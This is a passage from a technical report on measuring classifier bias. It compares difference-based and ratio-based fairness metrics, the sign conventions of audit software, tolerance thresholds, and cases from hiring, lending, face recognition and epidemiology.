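Swapping which outcome counts as positive can change a metric's size as well as its sign. Suppose a programmer labels rejection as the positive decision and "unqualified" as the positive class. Statistical parity difference changes from −0.16 to +0.16. But the true positive rate is now the share of unqualified applicants whom the classifier rejects, which is 0.80 in both groups, so equal opportunity difference changes from −0.10 to 0. The gap among qualified applicants now appears as a false positive rate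 difference of +0.10. Auditors often see this labelling in models that predict loan default.

### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare. Žliobaitė lists three options for k groups: every pair, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons; each group against all the others combined, which takes k; and each group against a reference group, which takes k − 1. The largest gap over all pairs is the highest rate minus the lowest.

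Suppose the hiring example also has a group C with 250 applicants, of whom the classifier selects 75, or 30%.

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against reference group A | – | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Against everyone else | 0.19 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

The highest rate minus the lowest is 0.26. Group B's gap is smaller when measured against everyone else than against group A, because everyone else includes group C, whose rate is even lower. Kamiran and Calders compare one group with everyone else when they merge all the other groups into a single favoured group.

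That approach makes a group's result depend on the sizes of the other groups. If group C had 2,500 applicants and the same selection rate of 30%, everyone outside group B would have a combined rate of 0.37. Group B would then appear slightly favoured, with a gap of +0.03, although no group's selection rate had changed. Comparisons with a fixed reference group avoid this problem but require a defensible choice of reference. AIF360 leaves that choice to the user, who supplies lists of privileged and unprivileged groups.

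The auditor may then want one number. Based on conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest gap. The auditor could also sum the gaps, weighted by group size, but a small group would barely affect the total. Reporting the largest gap protects small groups better, though chance tends to inflate it as the number of groups grows.

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines a difference as the highest group rate minus the lowest. For equalized odds, the library calculates this separately for true and false positive rates and reports the larger result, so the two gaps can involve different pairs of groups. They do in the guide's example of 18 people in three groups. The true positive rates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so the largest gap is 0.2, between the second and third groups. The largest false positive gap is between the first group, with a rate of 1, and the second,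 with a rate of 0. Fairlearn therefore reports an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the highest possible value. That value is based on only three people, the two in the first group and the one in the second who have a negative true label.

### How the software differs

The difference in selection rates has several names across audit tools, and its sign varies between them. The table includes *Metrics*, the guide to an open-source library from Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, and *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, from IBM's documentation for its commercial product watsonx.governance.

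| Tool | Name | Direction | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity difference | Highest rate minus lowest | 0.16 |
| AIF360 | Statistical parity difference, or mean difference | Unprivileged group minus privileged | −0.16 |
| IBM watsonx.governance | Statistical parity difference | Positive if the reference group does better | 0.16 |
| AWS SageMaker Clarify | Difference in positive proportions in predicted labels | Favoured group minus disfavoured | 0.16 |
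| Holistic AI | Statistical parity | "Difference between success rates" | 0.16 or −0.16 |

IBM's products use opposite sign conventions. In AIF360 a negative value means that the unprivileged group does worse, while in watsonx.governance it means that the monitored group, which corresponds to group B, does better. The watsonx.governance page also gives the range as 0 to 1 just before explaining what values below 0 mean. An older IBM page, for Watson OpenScale, prints a formula that divides group B's number of favourable outcomes by group A's, then subtracts the ratio of the group sizes, which is not a difference in selection rates. For the hiring example this gives 200/560 − 500/1,000, or −0.14. This is probably a typesetting mistake, but anyone who copied the formula would get the wrong number.

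If the user supplies the true labels but no predictions, the AIF360 function computes the difference in base rates. In the hiring example that difference is −0.20, which describes the applicants and not the classifier.

SageMaker Clarify defines "recall difference" as the favoured group's true positive rate minus the other group's, which is +0.10 in the hiring example. Its "specificity difference" subtracts in the opposite order, but because specificity is one minus the false positive rate, a positive value still means that the disfavoured group gets fewer favourable outcomes. Clarify's disparate impact ratio has the disfavoured group's rate in the numerator, so a ratio below 1 indicates the same disadvantage as a difference above 0.

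These conventions matter more to Amazon's customers now that AWS has closed Clarify to new customers, as of July 30, 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to compute the measures themselves, describing them as "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency". The sign convention, however, is not standard. A company that replaced Clarify with AIF360 and kept its old alert for values above +0.1 would stop detecting disadvantage to group B.

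### The tolerance of 0.1

A common tolerance for these differences is plus or minus 0.1. Holistic AI, without giving a reason, lists −0.1 to 0.1 as the "fair area" for the differences in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and accuracy, and for the average odds difference.

The research behind the measures gives no basis for the 0.1 tolerance either. Hardt and colleagues require exact equality. Kamishima and colleagues call decisions unfair if a measure is worse than a "pre-specified level", but give no value for it. Fairlearn's guide sets no tolerance for differences. AWS gives an example in which a model approves loans for 60% of one group and 50% of another, and leaves the user to decide whether the gap matters. The 0.1 tolerance is also not equivalent to the four-fifths rule, since a difference of −0.1 matches a ratio of 0.8 only when group A's selection rate is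 0.5. The tolerance appears to be a round number that became a convention without being derived.

Nobody seems to have calculated the range for each measure, since Holistic AI's list gives the same −0.1 to 0.1 for measures on different scales. One is Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When selection rates are near one half, that standard deviation is about 0.5, so a Cohen's d of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 5 percentage points. Another is the "2SD-Rule", which expresses the gap in standard deviations of the kind courts use and whose name implies a threshold of 2. With the applicant numbers in the hiring example, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations would allow a gap of less than 0.3 percentage points.

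Even among differences in rates, a tolerance of 0.1 is stricter for some measures than for others. The hiring example fails on statistical parity difference, at −0.16, and passes on average odds difference, at −0.05. Its equal opportunity difference is exactly on the boundary, where a rounding error in the software could decide the result. When the false positive rates are equal, average odds difference is half the true positive gap, so a classifier can pass with a gap of up to 0.20, twice the limit under equal opportunity difference.

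## How a difference and a ratio of the same rates diverge

An auditor who knows the difference between two rates needs only one more number, the larger rate, to work out their ratio. If p is the larger rate and q the smaller, then

1 − q/p = (p − q)/p

The left side is one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger. This report calls it the relative gap, because it is the proportion by which the smaller rate falls short of the larger. The right side is the absolute difference divided by the larger rate. In the hiring example, the selection rates are 0.56 and 0.40, so the relative gap is 0.16/0.56 = 0.29 and the ratio is 0.71. The true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70, so the relative gap is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 and the ratio is 0.875.

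The difference and the ratio always show the same group as having the lower rate, but a disparity can be large by one measure and small by the other because the ratio also depends on the size of the larger rate.

### What one tolerance guarantees about the other

The relative gap is the difference between two rates divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, the relative gap is at least as large as the difference. A ratio of at least 0.8 means a relative gap of at most 0.2, so the difference is also at most 0.2.

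A classifier within the common tolerance of 0.1 for the difference in selection rates is certain to pass the four-fifths rule only if it selects at least half of the group it selects more often. If that group's selection rate is p, a difference of 0.1 is a relative gap of 0.1/p, which is 0.2 or less only if p is at least 0.5.

| Larger rate | Difference when the ratio is 0.8 | Ratio when the difference is 0.1 |
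|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the last row the classifier selects 10% of one group and nobody from the other, yet the difference is only 0.1.

A maximum difference of 0.1 is stricter than a minimum ratio of 0.8 when the larger rate is above one half, and less strict when it is below. Selection rates of 0.90 and 0.75 pass the ratio test (0.83) but fail the difference test (0.15), while rates of 0.20 and 0.12 fail the ratio test (0.60) but pass the difference test (0.08). Raghavan and Kim's two employers, one hiring about 2% of applicants and the other most of them, get opposite results for the same reason.

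### Yeh and colleagues' bounds

*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. Black defendants are twice as likely to suffer the error, but the difference is only 0.01, which looks negligible. Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams, whose papers at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness used one of the two measures in training, why they chose it. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers had.

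They write ε_d for the difference without its sign and ε_r for the relative gap, so that zero means equality on both scales. After proving the identity, they show that ε_r always lies between ε_d and 1. If both rates lie between a and b, the range is narrower:

ε_d/b ≤ ε_r ≤ ε_d/(a + ε_d)

The relative gap is smallest when the larger rate is at the top of the range, b, and largest when the smaller rate is at the bottom, a. The table gives the formula's results for a difference of 0.1 and three ranges of equal width.

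| Both rates lie between | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

So a difference of 0.1 is compatible with a wide range of ratios when rates may be close to zero, but only a narrow range when they are all high.

When the rates lie in a narrow range from a to b, Yeh and colleagues propose estimating ε_r by the midpoint of its two bounds. They prove that the error is at most (1 − a/b)/2, but an algebra mistake makes this limit much looser than necessary. The largest possible error is (1 − √(a/b))²/2. For rates between 0.85 and 0.94, that is about 0.001, compared with 0.048 by their formula.

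The paper also mistakenly states that a classifier within a tolerance T on the ratio scale is within any smaller tolerance on the difference scale, a slip that matters more to an auditor than the previous one. The guarantee covers only T and larger tolerances. For example, rates of 0.90 and 0.75 have a relative gap of 0.17, which is within a tolerance of 0.2, but their difference of 0.15 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1.

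### Random models and trained models

Yeh and colleagues then checked which combinations of ε_d and ε_r occur in practice by comparing groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy in two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, whom they grouped as African-American or Caucasian, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. LIAR contains political statements, grouped by the speaker's party, and the task is to predict which are lies.

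The models were logistic regressions, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight, add up the results and convert the total to a probability. Yeh and colleagues drew the weights at random between −10 and 10 instead of training the models, and did this 1.5 million times for each setting. For accuracy, the points (ε_d, ε_r) fell close to a straight line, because nearly all the models had accuracies between 0.3 and 0.7. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and their points covered much of the area the theory allows.

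The researchers repeated the sampling after removing race or party from the inputs, along with features that closely reveal it. This kept the differences in the two error rates small, but the relative gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A model given a person's group can produce a difference of 1 by deciding on group alone, which is rarely possible without that information. Yeh and colleagues infer that a limit on the difference may have no effect, because many models would meet it anyway. However, sampling random weights shows which results are possible and is only weak evidence about the models that developers deploy.

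In one of their two training experiments, they trained models to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and unfairness, measuring unfairness by ε_d in half the runs and by ε_r in the other half. They tried 100 weightings with 100 random starting points each. Both versions produced models along nearly the same line. This is because ε_r is ε_d divided by the larger rate, so penalising ε_r is the same as penalising ε_d with a different weight.

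In the other experiment they used a Seldonian algorithm, a training method that guarantees with high confidence that a model stays within a chosen limit. They ran it 1,000 times at each of six limits from 0.025 to 0.2. Here the choice of measure mattered when they limited the gap in false negative rates on COMPAS. The models trained on the ratio stayed on a line, while those trained on the difference had widely varying relative gaps.

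For false positive rates on COMPAS, the models trained on the difference fell along one line, and those trained on the ratio fell along two lines below it. Yeh and colleagues take this as confirmation that training on the ratio also forces the difference down. But the relative gap is the difference divided by the larger of the two groups' rates, so a model below the line, which has a smaller relative gap for the same difference, must have a higher rate in that group. The models trained on the ratio therefore achieved better ratios partly by wrongly flagging more people.

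Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the ratio unless their application gives them a reason to prefer the difference, in which case they should report both. They accept that a law might require the difference, or that one measure might be mathematically easier to train with. Their results cover only two groups at a time. The main support for their default is that a limit on the ratio also limits the difference, while the reverse is not true. This makes the ratio stricter at the same numerical tolerance, though an auditor can also make the difference stricter by choosing a smaller tolerance. The next section considers whether the ratio measures the right thing.

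### How a ratio can improve when the difference does not

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes a model trained on loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The model predicted default 2.78 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, but the difference between the two rates was only 0.024, well inside the usual tolerance of 0.1. Narla then applied a Fairlearn method that sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise their rates of predicted default.

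The ratio fell from 2.78 to 0.97, almost perfect equality, while the difference fell only from 0.024 to 0.018. Most of the change in the ratio came from a larger denominator. The model had predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers in every income quarter, but after the adjustment it did so for about 40%, twice the actual default rate. Part of that rise was a side effect of the method, which also changed what the cut-offs were meant to optimise. Still, an auditor who saw only the ratio would report a success and miss the tenfold increase in predicted defaults.

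In Narla's data on agricultural loans, the ratio rose from 0.65 to 1.04, while the difference more than tripled, from 0.009 to 0.031. The ratio and the difference are not strictly comparable, because the ratio compares partnerships with corporations, while the difference is the largest gap among all types of business.

### Counting rejections instead of selections

An auditor who counts rejections instead of selections gets the same difference with the opposite sign, but a different ratio.

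| Rate | Group A | Group B | B minus A | B divided by A | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants selected | 0.56 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| All applicants rejected | 0.44 | 0.60 | +0.16 | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The last two rows describe the same decisions about the same 800 qualified applicants. Group B's true positive rate is 87.5% of group A's, which would satisfy a minimum ratio of 0.8. But when false negative rates are compared, qualified people in group B are 1.5 times as likely as those in group A to be turned away, so the smaller-to-larger ratio is 0.67, which would fall below that minimum.

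The relative gaps for selections and rejections have the same numerator, p − q, but different denominators. The auditor divides by the larger selection rate, p, for selections and by the larger rejection rate, 1 − q, for rejections. The relative gap is therefore larger for rejections whenever p + q is more than 1. The choice between them matters a lot for qualified applicants, whose selection rates add up to 1.5, but very little for applicants overall, whose selection rates add up to 0.96.

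Yeh and colleagues' default is incomplete because it does not specify which outcome to count. They used false negative rates in their experiments on equal opportunity. True positive rates would have given the same differences but different ratios.

The effect is largest when one outcome is rare. In Narla's unadjusted Lending Club model, the reported ratio and difference imply that the model predicted default for about 3.75% of the lowest income quarter and 1.35% of the highest. The shares predicted to repay are then 96.25% and 98.65%, a ratio of 0.98, so the groups look almost equal when compared by the ratio of predicted repayments, but very unequal by the ratio of predicted defaults. In the Boston police drug tests, the ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but Black officers and cadets tested positive more than four times as often as white ones.

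Pedreschi and colleagues write that the EU's Court of Justice has put more emphasis on the ratio of denials, while US courts mainly use the ratio of approvals. To find out whether the choice of measure matters, they searched a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers for the situations in which a protected group fared worst, such as foreign workers applying for a particular kind of loan. They ranked the situations by several measures and compared the top 1,000 from each list.

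The approval-ratio and denial-ratio lists had the least in common of the lists compared. An analyst using the approval ratio would miss a situation where the protected group's denial rate was 7.8 times the other group's, although a ratio of 2.1 was enough to get onto the denial-ratio list. The list based on the difference overlapped much more with the approval-ratio list than with the denial-ratio list.

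Even the US guidelines do not use the approval ratio in every case. If group B's pass rate is 80% or more, the four-fifths rule cannot flag the test, because group A's rate cannot exceed 100%. The official questions and answers that accompany the guidelines allow a comparison of failure rates in such cases, according to the Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?*

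### Moving the cut-off

An organisation can also improve one ratio and worsen the other just by changing how many people it accepts. The lawyer James Scanlan has written about this pattern since 1987. His *Brief of James P. Scanlan as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (2014) explained it to the US Supreme Court in a housing case and argued that a federal disparate-impact rule was too vague to be constitutional.

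In his example, two groups take a test. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's. If 80% of group A passes, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below group A's average and 0.34 standard deviations below group B's, so 63% of group B passes. If the tester lowers the cut-off until 95% of group A passes, 87% of group B passes.

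Lowering the cut-off, with everyone's score unchanged, makes the test fairer by the ratio of pass rates but less fair by the ratio of failure rates. The ratio of pass rates rises from 0.79 to 0.92, so the test now passes the four-fifths rule, which it failed before. Group B's failure rate was 1.85 times group A's (37% against 20%) and is now 2.6 times (13% against 5%). The difference between the groups falls from 17 percentage points to 8, whether the auditor counts passes or failures.

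The two ratios diverge because lowering the cut-off changes the groups' rates by different proportions. It removes three quarters of group A's failures but only about two thirds of group B's, so the ratio of failure rates grows. It also increases group A's pass rate by 19% and group B's by 38%, so the ratio of pass rates moves towards 1. As the cut-off falls, the people who still fail come increasingly from the low end of the scale, where group B is most overrepresented.

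The difference also changes with the cut-off. The table extends the example to other cut-offs. Its pass rates are less rounded, so some figures differ slightly from Scanlan's.

| Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 1.04 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 9.0% | 0.45 | 1.14 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 22.6% | 0.57 | 1.29 | 17.4 |
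| 70% | 51.0% | 0.73 | 1.63 | 19.0 |
| 80% | 63.4% | 0.79 | 1.83 | 16.6 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 0.92 | 2.52 | 7.6 |

Both ratios rise down the table, which means less disparity in pass rates but more in failure rates. The difference is small when almost everyone fails, peaks at nearly 20 points when about 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass, and shrinks again when almost everyone passes. An auditor who compares a selective employer with a lenient one can therefore find different disparities by any of these measures, even if the applicants' scores have the same distribution at both.

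Scanlan argues that regulators have misunderstood this. Since at least 1994, US agencies have encouraged banks to relax their lending criteria to help minority applicants, while judging the banks mainly by the ratio of rejection rates, which relaxed criteria tend to raise. He concludes in *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies* (Amstat News) that the lenders who complied most fully came to look the most discriminatory. His evidence is the arithmetic of cut-offs, not lenders' records, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding about particular banks.

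### When the pattern holds

Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) proved in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* that the pattern depends on the shape of the distributions, although Scanlan calls it nearly universal. It always holds if the ratio of group B members to group A members at each score never rises as the score rises. Two normal distributions with the same spread meet this condition. If their spreads differ, the pattern fails over part of the range. In one of the paper's examples, a 10% difference in spread was enough to break it.

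It does hold for some real tests. Thomas and Hettmansperger modelled scores on the reading section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, with averages of 531 for white students and 429 for Black students and nearly equal spreads. At a cut-off of 600, the ratio of Black to white pass rates is 0.20 and the ratio of failure rates is about 1.3. At a cut-off of 400, the ratios are 0.68 and about 4.1. They object to Scanlan's use of the same model for arrests and school discipline, where no single score and cut-off determine the outcome.

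One ratio can also move away from equality while the other moves toward it when nobody sets a cut-off. Schield reports in *Statistical Literacy* that between 1983 and 1997 infant mortality fell for both Black and white Americans, but the ratio of Black to white mortality rose from 2.0 to 2.4. The ratio of survival rates moved slightly closer to equality, from 0.990 to 0.992. Schield points out that when two rates shrink, the ratio of the higher to the lower grows whenever the lower rate shrinks by a larger proportion, whatever the underlying distributions are.

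Scanlan rejects all the standard measures, including the difference, and proposes estimating how far apart the groups' average scores are. An auditor can do this from the two selection rates by assuming that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spreads. In the hiring example, selection rates of 0.56 and 0.40 imply averages 0.40 standard deviations apart. If the assumption is right, the estimate is the same at every cut-off. Scanlan concedes that the assumption rarely holds exactly, and that the method fails if an earlier stage has removed the low scorers. An auditor who has the classifier's scores can avoid the assumption by comparing the averages directly, as credit analysts do with the standardized mean difference.

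Scanlan's measure describes what causes the outcomes to differ, not how many people the difference affects. In his example, lowering the cut-off reduces the gap in pass rates from 17 per 100 people to 8. The extra passes matter to the applicants even if the distance between the groups' average scores stays the same.

### Ranking five face recognition systems

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose another alternative. They ask how many people an auditor would have to test before a statistical test could reliably detect the gap. A large gap shows up in a small sample, so a classifier is less biased if the required sample is larger. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the number needed from each group is approximately

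N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

The terms z_α and z_β depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed gap that the auditor accepts. They multiply every N by the same factor, so they do not affect which classifier ranks higher. With the paper's settings, detecting the gap between the hiring example's false negative rates of 0.20 and 0.30 would take 319 qualified applicants from each group. Counting the opposite outcome does not change N, so true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 give the same number.

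The measure, N, is a compromise between the difference and the ratio of error rates, and a lower N means more bias. If the error rates fall from 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.10 and 0.20, the difference stays at 0.10 but N drops from 319 to 213. If they fall from 0.20 and 0.40 to 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio stays at 2 but N rises from 88 to 213. When both rates are close to zero, N becomes very large, whereas the ratio can take almost any value.

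Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested whether the choice between a difference and a ratio affects a real comparison. They took the true positive rates of five face recognition systems from Wu and Bowyer's *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) and compared women with men within four racial groups. The true positive rate is the share of matching pairs of photographs that a system recognises as the same person. The table shows the results for white women and men, with rank 1 for the least biased system.

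| System | Women | Men | Difference in points | Ratio of error rates | N | Rank by difference | Rank by ratio | Rank by N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.67% | 86.22% | 9.56 | 1.69 | 279 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 89.44% | 96.56% | 7.11 | 3.07 | 205 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 90.11% | 97.11% | 7.00 | 3.42 | 193 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 92.67% | 95.78% | 3.11 | 1.74 | 946 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 95.78% | 98.78% | 3.00 | 3.46 | 462 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

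System 5 is the least biased by the difference and the most biased by the ratio, and system 1 is the reverse. System 1 fails to recognise 23% of the matching pairs for women and 14% for men. System 5 fails on 4% for women and 1% for men, so it is better for both sexes and has a smaller gap, but its errors fall more disproportionately on women. System 4 ranks first by N. The rankings are closer in some of the other racial groups. For Indian faces, the five systems rank in the same order by N and by the difference.

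The error ratio diverges from the difference because it compares errors rather than true positives. If the auditor divides the true positive rates instead, women's recognition rate is 89% of men's for system 1 and 97% for system 5. In all four racial groups, that ratio puts the five systems in the same order as the difference.

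## The arguments for differences and for ratios

The least biased classifier by difference may not be the least biased by ratio, as happened with the face recognition systems. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor needs some other reason to prefer one. Advocates of each measure give several reasons. Some concern the convenience of the formula, and most of those no longer apply after small changes to it. The rest concern what makes a disparity serious.

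### The case for the difference

The difference between two rates is always defined and lies between −1 and 1. Group B's rate divided by group A's has no upper limit and is undefined when group A's rate is zero. Software can avoid most of these problems by dividing the smaller rate by the larger. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is undefined only when both rates are zero, a case that Yeh and colleagues count as no gap. But if a classifier selects nobody from group B, the ratio is 0 whether it selects everyone in group A or one person in a thousand. The differences in those two cases are 1 and 0.001.

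Equal disparities in opposite directions also give differences equally far from zero, so they cancel when averaged. Suppose a classifier selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B for one job, and the reverse for another. Subtracting group A's rate from group B's gives differences of −0.20 and +0.20, which average zero. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 and wrongly suggest that the two jobs together favour group B. An analyst can correct this by averaging the logarithms of the ratios, −0.69 and +0.69.

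Label independence is harder to achieve with a ratio. The size of the difference is the same whether the auditor counts selections or rejections, but the ratio changes, and an auditor who knows only one of the two ratios cannot work out the other. A defender of ratios might reply that selection and rejection are not interchangeable, since, as Žliobaitė points out, discrimination can occur only where one outcome is better than another, as a loan is better than a refusal. Knowing which outcome is better lets the auditor identify the worse-off group, but it does not determine whether to use the ratio of approval rates or the ratio of refusal rates.

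Multiplying the difference by a group's size gives a number of people. At group A's selection rate, the classifier would have selected 280 of group B's 500 applicants instead of 200, a difference of 0.16 × 500 = 80 people. Among group B's 200 qualified applicants, the true positive rate gap of 0.10 amounts to 20 people. The ratio of 0.71 can't be converted to a number of people by itself. Selection rates of 1.4% and 1% have the same ratio but differ by only two people in a group of 500.

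The difference has the advantage only when an audit reports a single figure without the underlying counts. An auditor who has the ratio and knows that group B received 200 interviews can calculate the 80 extra interviews, because 200/0.714 is 280. The figure of 80 is also correct only if the employer would add interviews. If the number of interviews is fixed, Kamiran and Calders' formula applies, and the employer would move 53 interviews from one group to the other.

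The last argument is that differences are easier to use in training. Yeh and colleagues accept that this could be a reason to choose them if it makes the limit on unfairness convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Convex problems are usually much easier to solve. But Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, prove that limits on the difference and on the ratio are both linear in the groups' selection rates. The four-fifths rule shows why. If p is the higher rate and q the lower, then q/p ≥ 0.8 is the same condition as

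q − 0.8p ≥ 0

In the hiring example, q − 0.8p is 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.56 = −0.048, which is below zero, so the classifier fails the ratio test. A tolerance of 0.1 for the difference gives the condition q − p ≥ −0.1, which is no simpler. Yang and colleagues also show that the most accurate classifier has the same general form under either limit. It adjusts each person's cut-off according to the groups they probably belong to.

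The ratio is harder to use as a penalty in the training objective than as a limit, because the penalty has a rate in its denominator and changes abruptly when that rate is small. This is a reason for developers to impose the ratio as a limit, but it does not affect which measure an auditor should report.

### The case for the ratio

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, makes a full case for the ratio as groundwork for theorems on the limits of fair learning. Than compares the groups' risks, where a group's risk is the average loss that a classifier's decisions impose on it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, a group's risk is its error rate.

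Than compares risks of 0.51 and 0.50 with risks of 0.02 and 0.01. Both pairs differ by 0.01, but one group's risk is only 2% higher than the other's in the first pair, which hardly matters, and twice as high in the second. A limit on the difference treats the two cases alike, so Than concludes that it is too lenient when risks are low.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on what the auditor wants to limit. In both cases the classifier harms one extra person in every 100. That person loses the same interview or loan whether 50 others lose theirs or only one does. An auditor who wants to reduce the number of people harmed has no reason to treat the second case as worse.

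Than's broader claim is that the ratio expresses proportional harm, as relative risk does in epidemiology. This matters most when a model improves. Suppose retraining a classifier lowers the false negative rate from 0.10 to 0.03 in group A and from 0.20 to 0.09 in group B. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, while the ratio grows from 2 to 3. In Than's view, the smaller difference hides a widening inequity. But group B's rate fell by 11 percentage points and group A's by 7, so more people per 100 benefited in the group that was worse off. An auditor who calls this a setback must already believe that the ratio is the right measure of inequity.

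A third argument is that ratios can be compared across settings. Than notes that a ratio of 1.5 means 50% more risk whether the lower risk is 0.001 or 0.3, so a regulator could apply one threshold to many kinds of decision. But that ratio corresponds to 5 extra cases per 10,000 people in the first setting and 1,500 in the second.

This argument has better support in medicine. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, the protocol for a study of how reviewers present treatment effects, cites evidence that relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones. If a drug halves the risk of death in high-risk patients, a reasonable first guess is that it also halves the risk in low-risk patients. But the ratio between two groups' outcomes need not be as consistent as a drug's relative effect. In Scanlan's example, the ratio of pass rates changed with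 the cut-off although everyone's score stayed the same.

Than's remaining argument is that ratios match legal thresholds, in particular the four-fifths rule. A developer who must meet that rule should compute the ratio it uses. But the rule is a guideline that courts have never treated as decisive, and the EEOC has moved to rescind it. It also doesn't fit well with the argument from proportional harm, because it compares rates of a benefit, while Than mostly compares rates of a harm. If a classifier selects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, the rejection rates are 80% and 90%. Group B's risk of rejection is 1.125 times group A's, but the impact ratio is 0.5. Than writes that controlling the ratio of risks guarantees compliance, but this is true only if the developer defines "risk" as the chance of selection.

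### Whether a ratio is free of scale

Several of these arguments rest on the claim that a ratio does not depend on scale, so it stays the same if both rates double. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes this property along with the corresponding one for differences, which is that adding the same amount to everyone's risk changes relative measures but not absolute ones.

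Multiplying both groups' rejection rates by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged but can change the ratio of acceptance rates. Suppose one classifier rejects 1% of group A and 2% of group B, and another rejects 40% and 80%. The ratio of rejection rates is 2 for both. The acceptance rates are 99% and 98% for the first classifier and 60% and 20% for the second, so the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.99 for the first and 0.33 for the second. The classifiers are therefore equally unequal when the auditor counts rejections, but the second is much more unequal when the auditor counts acceptances.

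No formula can measure the size of a gap and also stay the same both when the two rates are multiplied by the same number and when the opposite outcome is counted instead. Rates of 0.80 and 0.40 have a ratio of 2, but the rates for the opposite outcome are 0.20 and 0.60, a ratio of 3. Rates of 0.50 and 0.25 also have a ratio of 2, but the opposite rates are 0.50 and 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. Scaling the first pair up or down before switching outcomes can produce any ratio above 1. A measure unaffected by both changes would have to give all these pairs the same score, so it could show that a gap exists but not how large it is.

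One response is to accept that selections and rejections need different formulas. *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* makes this argument about health, where analysts can measure either how much health people have or how far they fall short of full health. It is reasonable to require that the two measures rank populations in the same order, but too demanding to require the same formula for both. In the hiring example, the relative gap in selections is 0.16/0.56 = 0.29. An auditor who has only the rejection rates can always get the same result by dividing their difference by one minus group A's rejection rate, which equals group A's selection rate (0.56 here).

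This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to make the choice that caused it, which is whether selections or rejections set the standard. The auditor could equally have started from rejections, divided 0.16 by 0.60 to get 0.27, and built a matching formula for selections.

Yang and colleagues avoid that decision by computing the ratio for both outcomes and keeping the lower one. They compare each group with the whole population, but the method also works for two groups. Among qualified applicants in the hiring example, the smaller-to-larger ratio is 0.875 for selections and 0.67 for rejections, so the combined measure is 0.67. The method is strict because, with a minimum of 0.8, the two rates can never differ by more than about 0.11, and a gap that large is allowed only when the higher rate is about 0.56. The lower rate must be at least 0.9375 when the higher is 0.95, and at least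 0.04 when the higher is 0.05.

### The same debate in epidemiology

Epidemiologists had this argument years earlier, over whether health gaps between social groups were growing or shrinking. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, use US prostate cancer deaths as an example. Between 1990 and 2005 the death rate fell by 31% among Black men and 36% among white men. The ratio of the Black to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38, while the difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000. Several studies had reported only the ratio and concluded that the inequality had increased.

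Harper and colleagues then imagine a treatment that cuts the rates to 2.2 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be 2.2, almost the same as in 1990, although almost no one would die of prostate cancer. They doubt that many people would call this worse than 1990.

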